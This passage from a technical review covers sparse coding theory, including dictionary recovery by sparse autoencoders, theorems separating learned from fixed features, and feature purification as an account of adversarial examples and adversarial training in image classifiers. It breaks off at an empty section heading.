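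The result is less of a problem for theories of feature learning than for interpretability. A theorem about what a layer learns from x = Mz + ξ requires the layer's input to have a sparse code, whether earlier layers learned that code or passed it on from the text. But because the code may come from the text, a good fit is poor evidence that training produced the atoms. This also applies to the measurements of Deng and colleagues, whose controls were artificial distributions instead of untrained networks.

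### What a one-layer encoder misses

The encoder of a standard autoencoder is a single layer, so overlapping atoms can mislead it even if its dictionary is correct, as in the earlier example with three atoms in two dimensions. The same problem arises when the encoder has to estimate probabilities. Suppose that each atom has length 1 and is either absent or present with strength 1, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate. If we know that atom j is absent, the log-odds that atom i is present equal ⟨Mᵢ, x⟩ plus a constant. If we know that atom j is present, they equal

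⟨Mᵢ, x⟩ − ⟨Mᵢ, Mⱼ⟩

plus the same constant, because atom j accounts for part of the inner product. The encoder therefore needs to judge whether atom j is present, and the evidence for that is in a different inner product, ⟨Mⱼ, x⟩.

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove that if an atom overlaps with another without being parallel to it, no function of a single inner product with x gives the exact probability that the atom is present. This limitation always affects some atoms of an overcomplete dictionary. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, but not TopK autoencoders, where a unit's output depends on how it ranks against the others.

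BeFOND drops the autoencoder's encoder and finds each code by repeated updates in which overlapping units suppress one another. A version with about 524,000 units was tested on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. One test measured how well the single most useful unit detects a given concept, averaged over 113 tasks. BeFOND scored 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka autoencoder, a recent one-pass design. Another test measured whether changing a unit alters one attribute of a represented thing without altering the others. BeFOND scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for the best one-pass autoencoder trained on the same amount of text.

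Repeated updates alone did not produce these gains. Another method that found its codes iteratively but learned its dictionary with a standard optimiser scored 75.1% and 0.685, below the one-pass autoencoders. Vafaii and colleagues also cite experiments by Vitória Barin-Pacela and others in which better inference on an autoencoder's existing dictionary did not close the gap in recovering the true features, because the dictionary itself was the limiting factor.

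Some atoms are rare, and plain gradient descent corrects an atom that is 1,000 times rarer about 1,000 times more slowly. BeFOND rescales its updates to compensate, whereas many theorems about feature learning avoid the problem by assuming that all atoms are about equally common.

### Circles and hierarchies

Some concepts may not fit a dictionary of separate directions. Costa and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week with a multidimensional feature. They also cite a network that was trained on a simple copying task and learned "onion-like" representations that no linear readout can access.

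Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal angles on a circle. One can still write each day as a combination of atoms, but only by breaking one of the model's assumptions. If each day has its own atom, neighbouring atoms overlap strongly (their cosine is about 0.62), which breaks the assumption of low coherence. If the atoms are instead the circle's two perpendicular axes and their negatives, an input that mentions a day usually activates two of them, with strengths that depend on each other, which breaks the assumption of independence. The equation x = Mz still holds in both cases, but the theorems that rely on these assumptions do not apply directly.

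Hierarchies raise a similar problem. In the geometry that Costa and colleagues study, a concept's direction is at right angles to those of its subtypes, while the directions of subtypes at the same level may overlap. Standard autoencoders and one designed for hierarchies failed to recover this structure from artificial data arranged in such a tree. Costa and colleagues therefore replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, which subtracts each atom it selects before selecting the next. The resulting autoencoder preserved the relations within and between levels. On models of images and text, it also found meaningful features that a linear encoder can't reach.

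Their autoencoder still reconstructs its input as a sparse sum of atoms, so the evidence counts more against low coherence and one-pass encoders than against sparse codes. The representations in the copying task are harder to reconcile with sparse coding. If they were typical of large models, a linear dictionary would leave out part of what the network represents.

### Whether there is one right dictionary

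If the atoms are real, different autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same ones, but often they don't. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the most developed answer so far. They assume that every representation is exactly Mz, with at most k active atoms and non-negative strengths, and that M keeps sparse codes distinguishable, meaning ‖Mv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some constant γ > 0 and every v with at most 2k nonzero entries.

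If the inputs cover every combination of k atoms thoroughly enough, this dictionary can be proved to be essentially unique. No other exact dictionary that satisfies the same condition can describe every input with fewer than k atoms. A dictionary with fewer atoms in total must use at least 2k of them on some inputs. For example, someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might save a word by inventing a name for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word that removes the pavement.

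Real autoencoders have too few units to represent every atom, and they reconstruct their inputs only approximately. A second theorem covers this case. If an autoencoder with m units has the right sparsity and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms except the m most common. Larger autoencoders should therefore recover more atoms, beginning with the most common.

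The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers on the order of √m atoms for an autoencoder with m units, or about 100 atoms for 10,000 units. As the exponent falls from 2 towards 1, roughly its value for word frequencies, the guaranteed number stops growing with m. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

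The theory also explains why concepts seem to split. Suppose "pet", "dog" and "cat" each have an atom, and the pet atom is active whenever either of the others is. With only one unit for these three atoms, the best choice is a unit that responds to all pets. With two, the best choice is one unit for pet-plus-dog and one for pet-plus-cat, so the general concept seems to disappear. With three, each atom can have its own unit, so the general concept reappears.

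Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 units had matches in every larger one. Between autoencoders trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. A unit for words beginning with "a" became worse as the autoencoder grew and then recovered at the largest sizes, as the theory predicts. This decline disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many units per input as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on active units had caused the splitting.

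These results are more encouraging than the 0.37% agreement in Qwen2.5, but the two are not directly comparable because Chen and colleagues required a cosine above 0.9, compared runs from different random starts, and studied a layer inside a language model. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, which is far closer than chance in thousands of dimensions, but two directions at that angle may not be estimates of the same atom. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next.

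They argue that features with more than one dimension, such as curves and circles, can arise from correlations in how strongly atoms are active, even if the atoms' directions are unrelated. In their embedding models, small sets of units traced out such shapes for dates and colours. This argument keeps the dictionary but drops the assumption that atoms are active independently of one another.

They also compared the largest autoencoders for the two embedding models, which came from different developers. About 11,000 of the 131,072 units in one had a counterpart in the other that was active on much the same texts, including units for mechanical bearings and for comments in source code. This agreement suggests that the units reflect something in the text rather than accidents of one network. It doesn't show that the networks had to learn this structure, since transformers with random weights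 also pass on sparse structure from their inputs. Repeating the comparison with untrained embedding models would show how many of the shared units depend on training.

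## Learned features compared with fixed features

Two groups of theorists have proved that networks that learn features can have an advantage over fixed-feature methods, such as the neural tangent kernel, on sparse coding data. In one case the learner must identify which atoms matter for the label, and in the other it must find a weak signal among noise. Without such a difficulty, a network might not need to learn features even if the data follow the sparse coding model exactly, because a fixed-feature method with enough features could do just as well.

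### A label that depends on a few patterns

In the noiseless data model of Shi and colleagues, the label depends on how many of the r class-relevant patterns are present. The other d − r patterns are background, and each is present with probability p. The learner is not given the dictionary or the set of relevant patterns.

The theorem applies to a two-layer network trained on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero only when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. It guarantees that, with high probability, the network's error falls to any chosen level ε at some point in training. The theorem requires r to be at least of order log² d, p to be at least of order r²/d, and the number of neurons to be at least d and at least of order r¹²/ε^(3/2). For r = 5 and ε = 10%, the last expression is about 8 billion. Simulations with r = 5 succeeded with a few hundred neurons,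 so the requirement seems to come mostly from the method of proof.

Because the label depends only on a count, the network needs only one direction, which is the sum of the relevant atoms. An input's inner product with this sum gives the count, up to a constant and a scale. A network with 3(r + 1) neurons, all pointing in this direction but with different biases, can compute the label from the count. The useful feature is therefore a mixture of r atoms, whereas most neurons in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem end up dominated by a single atom.

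### Two steps to a good feature

The first gradient step roughly finds this direction. It moves a neuron's weight along atom j in proportion to the average of y zⱼ over all inputs, with inputs that don't activate the neuron counted as zero. (Shi and colleagues first shift each zⱼ to have mean zero.) At the random start, many patterns determine whether the neuron is active, so no small group of them has much influence. For a relevant pattern, the average is therefore close to the pattern's correlation with the label times the fraction of inputs that activate the neuron. For a background pattern, it is close to zero because the pattern is independent of the label. Strong weight decay erases the random starting weights in the same step, leaving roughly the sum of the relevant atoms.

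The remaining errors are small but numerous. Suppose a neuron has weight 1 on each relevant pattern and ±0.1 on each of 1,000 background patterns, half of which are present in a typical input. The background then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is larger than the difference of 1 between the neuron's responses to four and five relevant patterns.

The second step reduces these errors, which arise because a background pattern slightly affects whether the neuron is active. This effect is smaller after the first step. Shi and colleagues add noise to the neurons' inputs during both steps so that enough examples still activate each neuron. In the remaining steps, the hidden weights barely move, and the network learns output weights for features that are now good. This last stage is close to an ordinary convex problem, like training on fixed features, except that the features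 were learned from the data.

### What fixed features cannot do

To show that the features must depend on the data, Shi and colleagues use the rule that y = +1 when an odd number of relevant patterns is present. Suppose each pattern appears independently in half of the inputs. The labels produced by any two different relevant groups then agree exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated. With d = 100 and r = 5, there are about 75 million possible groups, each with its own labelling function. Linear combinations of N fixed features span at most N dimensions, so a modest number of fixed features can't approximate all of these functions well, whereas a network only has to learn the one that generated its labels.

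The theorem, which builds on a result by Amit Daniely and Eran Malach, covers any N features with values between −1 and 1 and any output weights of length at most B. If r is odd and 3 < r ≤ d/16, some problem in the family forces a hinge loss of at least

p(1 − √(2N) B/2^r).

The loss can therefore be well below p only if N or B is exponentially large in r. The result also applies to kernels that a polynomial number of features can approximate, including the Gaussian kernel.

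The bound is proportional to p, so it is weak when the code is sparse. If each background pattern appears in 1% of inputs, the bound rules out only losses below about 0.01. The hard problem in the proof mixes two kinds of input. A fraction p of the inputs contain each pattern with probability one half. In the rest, the relevant patterns are either all present or all absent, which makes the label easy to predict. The difficulty for fixed features therefore comes from the densely coded inputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show an advantage when p is near the lowest value their theorem allows.

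A high hinge loss also does not mean that a model mislabels many inputs. A model whose outputs all have the right sign but a magnitude of 0.01 makes no errors and has a loss of 0.99. Karp and colleagues raise this point about Daniely and Malach's result.

### Removing the structure from the inputs

In a second comparison, Shi and colleagues make every pattern, relevant or not, appear independently in half of the inputs. Under the odd-number rule, no single relevant pattern is then correlated with the label, so the signal that guided the first gradient step disappears.

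They prove that learning becomes hard for every algorithm in the statistical query model. Such an algorithm queries the fraction of examples that have some property and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ, without access to individual examples. The model covers nearly all common learning methods, including gradient descent on small batches. If C is the number of possible relevant groups, doing even slightly better than guessing requires at least ½C^(1/3) queries or a tolerance finer than 2/C^(1/3). This number of queries is about 10²⁸ for d = 1,000 and r = 50 but only 211 for d = 100 and r = 5, so the theorem gives a weak bound for small problems.

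The main exception is Gaussian elimination. Once the patterns in each input are known, every noiseless example gives an equation about which patterns are relevant, and slightly more than d examples are usually enough to identify them.

Removing the structure makes learning harder, but not always impossible. Shi, Wei and Liang (2023) show in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* that a network can still learn the odd-number rule from about d^r examples, with a width that grows exponentially in r but does not depend on d. The number of features that kernel methods need grows as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to r. Networks can therefore have an advantage even when the inputs don't indicate which patterns matter, although learning with 100 patterns and r = 5 would require about 10 billion examples.

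### The simulations

Shi and colleagues tested the theory on 50,000 artificial examples with n = 500 and d = 100. Half of the inputs came from the easy part of the mixture. They repeated the test with an interval rule, under which y = +1 when 20 to 30 of the 30 relevant patterns are present. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

| Method | Odd-number rule (r = 5) | Interval rule (r = 30) |
|---|---|---|
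| Trained network | 100% | 100% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 86.4% | 100% |
| Random features | 76.0% | 73.2% |
| Features after one gradient step | 52.2% | 41.0% |
| Features after two gradient steps | 100% | 100% |
| Trained network, structure removed | 52.0% | 100% |

The jump between one and two training steps supports their account of training. After one step, the best neuron had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the sum of the relevant atoms, yet a classifier using these features did worse than one using random features. After two steps, the best neuron's similarity was 0.997.

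The kernel's 86.4% accuracy is only slightly higher than the 84% that a majority vote among the five relevant patterns would score. The vote would score that high because it agrees with the odd-number rule on 22 of the 32 possible combinations. A classifier that got the easy half right and guessed on the rest would score 75%.

With the interval rule, the kernel matched the network, and removing the input structure did not hurt performance. The advantage of learned features and the need for structured inputs both depended on the label being difficult. In the simplest case, where y = +1 if more than half of the relevant patterns are present, a linear classifier on the raw input is enough because the inputs have no noise.

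### Real images with artificial labels

Shi and colleagues tested whether real labels are more like the odd-number rule or the interval rule. They trained a small "teacher" network on CIFAR-10, then used it to label a half-and-half mixture of CIFAR-10 images and Gaussian noise. A second network trained on the mixture learned the images about as well as it would have without the noise, but learned the noise more slowly and less accurately. They found a similar result with SVHN, a dataset of street-number photographs. When they replaced the noise with images from Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on the added images was higher than it had been on the noise.

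The same teacher network labelled all the inputs, so the inputs must have made the difference. But the teacher was trained on photographs and may behave more erratically on noise, which would make its labels there harder to learn. Shi and colleagues limited the teacher's size to reduce this problem, and a check on the handwritten digits of MNIST suggested that the labels were about equally complex on both kinds of input. Gaussian noise also lacks all the other regularities of photographs, so the experiment does not show that a sparse code in particular was responsible.

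### A weak signal among noisy patches

Karp and colleagues study a problem with a simple label, where the difficulty comes from noise. An image consists of L + 1 patches. One patch, in an arbitrary position, contains yw*, where y is the label and w* is a hidden unit vector. The others contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of log L/√L per coordinate, which is 0.09 for L = 10,000. As in the earlier calculation with many atoms, the accumulated noise overwhelms a linear classifier, but a threshold on each patch can remove the noise.

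Their convolutional network applies one filter w and one bias b to every patch:

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b) − ReLU(−⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b)].

When b is negative, each bracket is zero unless the absolute value of the inner product exceeds |b|. Karp and colleagues prove that, for large enough L, stochastic gradient descent starting from a small random w and b = 0 reaches an error of at most 1% using a number of examples and steps polynomial in L. They call this ability local signal adaptivity.

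At first, the signal patch pushes w towards w* with a roughly constant force. The noise patches push back in proportion to the component of w along w*, so alignment grows until the two forces are comparable. The other components of w stay tiny. The noise patches also push the bias b down, while the signal patch pushes it up. Once w is sufficiently aligned, the downward push is stronger, and b keeps falling until the error reaches 1%. Gradient descent therefore learns the threshold here, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li impose it on a schedule.

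The comparison is with the tangent kernel of the same kind of network at finite width. If the number of filters stays constant as L grows, this kernel has an error rate of at least 10% with probability at least 0.999 over the random filters, whatever its output weights and biases. The proof covers only noise vectors of about the same length as the signal. This result is much weaker than an exponential separation, because it shows only that the kernel needs more than a constant number of filters, and it does not cover kernels of infinite width.

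### Images on noisy backgrounds

Karp and colleagues also tested deeper networks on real images. They shrank CIFAR-10 images to a quarter of their area, placed them on larger backgrounds, and compared a WideResNet with its finite-width tangent kernel. The table shows how much of each method's noise-free accuracy remained at the strongest noise, as a share.

| Task and background | Network | Kernel |
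|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, photographs of plants | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Four vehicle classes, with animals in the other corners | 97.3% | 76.4% |
| Animals or vehicles, photographs of plants | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Animals or vehicles, Gaussian noise | 96.8% | 85.5% |

The first and third rows use the same images and backgrounds with different labels. The kernel lost 30% of its accuracy with ten classes and 7% with two, so here too the gap depends on the labels. In a smaller test on MNIST digits, the kernel matched the network without noise and fell behind as noise increased. Making the kernel 100 times wider did not prevent this, and the infinite-width kernel also deteriorated. The kernel may therefore perform worse on real images than the limit in the theorem suggests.

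The distribution of the inputs could instead explain part of these results. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) shows that kernels do much better when the inputs vary most along the directions that determine the label. Suppose the label is a quadratic function of 100 out of 10,000 dimensions. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, a kernel needs on the order of 10,000², or 100 million, examples to learn it. If they vary ten times as much along the 100 relevant directions, it needs on the order of 100², or 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

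On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, kernels and a two-layer network had similar accuracy. When Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the fine detail, which made the variance more even across directions, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's. Gaussian backgrounds have a similar effect on variance, so Karp and colleagues' results with them can be explained without a sparse signal. Their results with plant backgrounds are harder to explain this way, since photographs vary mostly in their coarse features.

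Theorems about sparse coding usually assume that every atom has the same average strength and that the noise is spread evenly, so the inputs vary equally in all directions. This is the least favourable case for a kernel, but real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others.

### Would knowing the dictionary be enough?

Some of these gaps would close if a kernel could use the true dictionary. Karp and colleagues note that several earlier separations disappear once the learner knows which directions matter. In their problem, the kernel's disadvantage also comes from not knowing w*, although they argue that their separation is different because the signal moves between patches. Someone who knew w* could solve the problem with a single fixed feature, by thresholding the inner product of w* with each patch and adding up the results.

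The features need a threshold as well as the right directions. Koehler and Risteski (2018), in *Representational Power of ReLU Networks and Polynomial Kernels*, consider x = Mz + ξ with a numerical label ⟨w, z⟩. A layer of ReLU neurons aligned with the atoms, followed by a linear readout, predicts the label almost as well as possible. When the noise is strong enough, polynomials of degree well below log n can do little better than always guessing zero, even if the atoms are the coordinate axes and so are known. Polynomials of degree of order (log n)² are enough, because they can closely approximate a ReLU over the range where the ReLU needs to suppress noise. These results concern what each kind of model can represent, and do not show that training would find the aligned neurons.

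Knowing the dictionary does not help with the odd-number rule, because the relevant patterns can be identified only from the labelled data. Shi and colleagues (2023) state the lower bound for atoms that are the coordinate axes, with r = d/16. Even in this case, fixed features have a hinge loss of nearly one half unless their number or the output weights are exponentially large. In the problems of Karp and of Koehler and Risteski, by contrast, a dictionary-learning algorithm could in principle find the directions without labels, leaving only the thresholds and a linear readout to fit.

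## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained network misclassifies it. The fast gradient method finds such an alteration, or perturbation, by computing how the network's output changes with each entry of the input, then moving the input a short distance in the direction that most lowers the network's score for the correct label. Adversarial training defends against such attacks by altering the training inputs at each step and updating the weights to classify the altered versions correctly. Zhao defines it as a min–max problem, in which training minimises the loss that an attacker maximises over all perturbations up to some size. Researchers call ordinary training clean training. A network's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation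 up to the chosen size.

Allen-Zhu and Li used the sparse coding model to explain why clean training leaves networks vulnerable to adversarial examples and what adversarial training changes. They argue that clean training already finds nearly the right features but adds a small, harmful component to each. Adversarial training mostly removes that component, without learning new features or discarding old ones. They call this feature purification.

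The data are those described earlier, with orthonormal atoms and the label y = sign(⟨w*, z⟩). The network is a sum of paired neurons,

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b)],

with slightly more pairs than atoms, small random initial weights and a shared threshold b.

### How a neuron comes to match one atom

At random initialization, a neuron's inner products with the atoms are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ₀. If n = d = 1,000,000, the neuron's length is about 1,000σ₀, and its largest inner product with any atom is usually around 5σ₀, or about half a percent of its length. But a few neurons have an inner product with one atom that is slightly larger than usual, while all their others stay below a slightly lower threshold. If that large inner product also has the same sign as the atom's weight in w*, Allen-Zhu and Li say the neuron has won a lottery ticket for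 that atom.

The advantage grows because of the threshold. Early in training the output is close to zero, so each input that activates a neuron changes its weights by about yx/2. The weight along atom j therefore changes in proportion to the average of y zⱼ over all inputs, counting inputs that don't activate the neuron as zero. The threshold is high enough that the other atoms together rarely activate the neuron, but the winning atom activates it by itself when it appears at full strength. An atom that strong also has a large influence on the label, so y tends to have the same sign as w*ⱼzⱼ, and the neuron moves further towards the atom.

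A losing atom contributes only when something else has activated the neuron, and its weight grows much more slowly than a winning atom's. The training schedule raises the threshold faster than the losing inner products grow but more slowly than the winning ones, so the losing ones stay below it. Throughout this phase the network's accuracy stays near 50%, although its neurons have already moved far from their random directions, a change that the neural tangent kernel can't describe.

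With as few as d^1.01 neurons, every atom has at least one winner. A neuron that wins an atom keeps it for the rest of training. Each neuron ends up with at most a constant number of large components, and a number of neurons proportional to d have exactly one large component.

### The dense mixture

The loss begins to fall in the second phase, and the harmful component builds up at the same time. The push on a neuron is now the average of

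y x / (1 + exp(y f(x)))

over the inputs that activate it. To see how this changes the neuron's weight along Mw*, the sum of all atoms weighted by w*, take the inner product of the push with Mw*. Without noise, ⟨Mw*, x⟩ = ⟨w*, z⟩. Since y is the sign of ⟨w*, z⟩, each example contributes

|⟨w*, z⟩| / (1 + exp(y f(x))),

which is never negative. Contributions from different examples can't cancel, so every neuron drifts towards Mw* until weight decay balances the drift.

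A rough count gives the size of this component. A neuron that has won atom j is active on about a fraction k/d of inputs, mainly those that contain atom j. Its weight along atom j receives a contribution from nearly all the inputs in which that atom appears. Its weight along any other atom receives a similar contribution, but only from the fraction k/d of inputs on which the neuron is active. For an atom with a positive weight in w*, the result, up to overall scale, is

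wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + c (k/d) Σ_{j′≠j} w*_{j′}M_{j′},

where c is of constant order. The sum is the dense mixture. Random initialisation isn't responsible for it: Allen-Zhu and Li point out that if every neuron started exactly on an atom, further clean training would still add the mixture.

Gradient descent adds Mw* to the weights even when strong dense noise makes this direction a poor classifier, because each update depends only on whether a small step in that direction would lower the loss.

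### Why a small perturbation is enough

This example again has a million atoms, with k = 200, active entries of about ±0.07, every entry of w* equal to ±1, and no noise. If the unspecified constants are 1, each neuron consists of one atom plus ±0.0002 times each of the others. The mixture of other atoms has length 0.0002 × 1,000 = 0.2, compared with 1 for the main atom.

On an ordinary input, an active atom contributes 0.07 to its neuron's inner product. The mixture contributes 0.0002 × ⟨w*, z⟩, or about 0.0002, since ⟨w*, z⟩ is typically about 1 in magnitude. If the threshold is 0.035, the output is typically about 0.5 in magnitude, and the mixtures in all 200 active neurons together add only 0.04. Removing them would therefore barely reduce the loss in clean training.

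A perturbation of length 0.02 along −yMw* changes the input, which has length 1, by 2%. It changes the coefficient of each atom by only 0.00002. But it is aligned with the mixture, so it changes each neuron's inner product by 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. Across all 200 active neurons, these changes add up to 0.8, which is enough to change the sign of a typical output of 0.5. If the neurons were pure atoms, the same perturbation would change the output by only 0.004.

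An attacker could still reverse the typical output of the pure neurons by concentrating on the 200 atoms that are present, which would take a perturbation of length about 0.035. A length of about 0.013 is enough against the mixtures, and a perturbation of length 0.001 along −yMw* would reverse a linear classifier. The threshold therefore provides much of the protection, and purification adds to it.

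Mw* depends on the data and the labelling rule but not on a network's random initialization, so the same perturbation also works against other networks trained on the same task. Allen-Zhu and Li propose that this is why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, an effect known as transfer.

### The guarantees and their range

The main theorems show that after clean training, the network classifies almost every new input correctly, but a perturbation of length about √d/k² along −yMw* makes it misclassify almost every input. This remains true with unlimited training data and far more training steps than the network needs, so overfitting can't be the cause. The theorems also show that after further adversarial training, the network withstands perturbations of length up to nearly 1/√k, which is close to the best any classifier could do.

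During the second stage, the total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length. In the example above, removing a mixture of length 0.2 from a neuron changes its squared length by about 4%. The proof compares the trained network with a copy whose mixtures have been removed. The two are so close that gradient descent can reach the copy's robust accuracy without changing the weights much.

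Training against the fast gradient method alone protects the network from every perturbation of the same length. Under the theorem's conditions, the output is nearly linear in the perturbation for most inputs. The best attack on a linear function is a single step along its gradient, which is the step the fast gradient method takes. The theorem does not prove that the final weights equal the atoms.

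Adversarial training has a proven advantage only if 1/√k exceeds √d/k², which requires k to be larger than about d^(1/3). Another step of the proof requires k to be smaller than about d^0.4. Even at the top of this range, the two lengths differ by a factor of only d^0.1, or about 4 for a million atoms, ignoring constants. The two networks differ nearly totally in accuracy at a suitable perturbation length, but the theorem allows only a modest difference in how large a perturbation each can withstand.

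The theorems cover only two-layer networks and rely on the simplifications noted earlier. Allen-Zhu and Li say that gradient descent would raise the thresholds by itself if the noise along individual atoms were strong enough, but they omit the proof. They also start adversarial training from a network already trained on clean data, whereas practitioners usually start from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li expect a random start to avoid the mixtures from the beginning.

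*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves a similar result for a different model of data. If the training set contains no "unlearnable" samples, adversarial training aligns at least one filter with the learnable feature, hardly memorises the noise, and achieves small robust error on new data.

### Why kernels and polynomials are not robust

In the previous section, fixed-feature methods failed because of noise or a difficult label. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that these methods can also fail without either, when an attacker may change every entry of the input by a small amount. In their problem, the atoms are the coordinate axes, and a linear classifier labels every unperturbed input correctly.

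If k is a sufficiently small power of d, changing each input entry by at most 1/k^100 is enough to make a predictor based on the network's neural tangent kernel wrong on about half of all inputs. This holds for any output weights and any number of neurons up to a fixed power of d. The same changes also defeat polynomials of constant degree. The adversarially trained network withstands far larger changes, up to about 1/k^1.76 per entry.

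The proof relies on z and −z being equally likely and having opposite labels. After slight smoothing, the kernel's output behaves like a low-degree polynomial p. The attacker can choose one dense perturbation δ at which p is large, and for most sparse inputs z, adding z or −z to δ hardly changes p. Then p(δ + z) and p(δ − z) have the same sign, so one of the two predictions must be wrong. A layer of threshold neurons aligned with the atoms avoids this error because the perturbation changes each neuron's input by only a tiny amount, which stays below the threshold and has no effect.

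The result is about what these models can represent, so no training method could overcome it. It is less useful as a guide to practice because it holds only for sufficiently large d, and the required power for k depends on the kernel's width.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in AlexNet and in ResNets with 16 and 34 layers on CIFAR-10. The table gives results for ResNet-34 after adversarial training starting from random weights and from clean-trained weights. Clean training alone gave 93.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under every attack.

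| Attack | Robust, random start | Clean, random start | Robust, clean-trained start | Clean, clean-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour value changed by up to 4/255 | 61.4% | 82.3% | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Each colour value changed by up to 8/255 | 45.7% | 71.6% | 46.0% | 73.7% |
| Perturbation of length 0.5 | 59.8% | 78.3% | 60.0% | 79.2% |
| Perturbation of length 1 | 42.3% | 64.3% | 42.2% | 65.5% |

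Starting adversarial training from clean-trained weights did no harm and slightly improved clean accuracy, as one would expect if clean training had already found most of each useful feature. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses the dense-mixture formula in its own account of why clean training can help adversarial training.

A more direct test compared each neuron's weights at different stages of training. Purification predicts a small cosine between a neuron's random and trained weights (a suggested 0.2 or less) and a large one between its clean-trained and adversarially trained weights (0.8 or more). It also predicts small cosines between different neurons. The measurements supported all three predictions.

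In an experiment on the deeper layers of ResNet-34, the whole network was first trained adversarially. The early layers were then frozen, and the later ones were reset to random weights and trained, first on clean examples and then adversarially. After the clean stage, robust accuracy was 0%, even though the frozen layers came from a robust network. After the adversarial stage, it was above 42%.

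The high cosines are less conclusive than they look. The last stage of training was stopped as soon as accuracy matched that of the original robust network, because individual neurons might change too much or even swap roles with longer training. Stopping early favours a small change, and therefore a high cosine. A high cosine also doesn't show what the training removed.

In other experiments, adjusting an image to excite one deep neuron as strongly as possible produced noise-like patterns for clean-trained networks but recognisable shapes, such as cars, for adversarially trained ones. When the lasso was used to rebuild adversarial perturbations from the features of robust networks, perturbations aimed at clean-trained networks needed more features than those aimed at robust ones. Both results are consistent with adversarial training removing something dense, but neither establishes that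 what it removed was a weighted sum of every atom.

### Predictive but fragile features

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes how Ilyas's group tested this. In one version, they altered each image so that a network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but networks trained on these images still learned to classify ordinary photographs, so the perturbations must have contained useful information. The 2026 paper adds that some adversarial examples may not use such features, and calls these adversarial bugs.

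The dense mixture is consistent with this view. When there is little noise, Mw* predicts the label well, but a small perturbation reverses the prediction. The accounts differ over what adversarial training does. Zhao describes distributions on which every robust classifier must ignore many weak but predictive features and lose accuracy. In the purification account, the network keeps all its atoms and loses almost no accuracy. Yet clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiments fell from 93.9% to between 64% and 84%. *Ignition Phase* (2025) calls such a drop common in adversarial training. A loss of predictive features would explain the drop, but the purification theorem does not.

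*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) presents a later theory that includes both robust and non-robust features. It assumes data in which robust features are strong and non-robust features are weaker but denser. On such data, adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) finds that features shared by several classes are useful for robust classification. We can learn little about these shared features from a theorem about two classes.

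### Interference between overlapping atoms

Another explanation is superposition, in which features with overlapping directions interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that sparsity keeps this interference small on natural inputs, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur naturally. Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy models and ResNet-18, and concluded in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Superposition would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since an attack on one feature works through many unrelated ones.

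Both accounts attribute adversarial examples to many small effects that add up only under attack. But interference requires overlapping directions, and Allen-Zhu and Li's atoms are orthogonal. Their theorem therefore shows that adversarial examples can arise without superposition. It doesn't establish which cause matters more in real networks. Superposition is plausible in networks such as ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers.

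Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined how adversarial training affects a model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU layer. In one experiment, 30 features had strengths of up to 6 and the other 70 had strengths of up to 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinarily trained model kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels.

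Adversarial training may clean features that are stronger than the attack and discard those that are weaker, which would reconcile this result with purification. Here the model discarded whole features instead of cleaning them. The perturbations were a tenth as long as the average input and at least several times larger than any weak feature, so keeping those features would have been of little use. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, every active atom has a strength of at least 1/√k and the perturbations are shorter than that, so there are no weak atoms to discard.

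### Neurons that average many atoms

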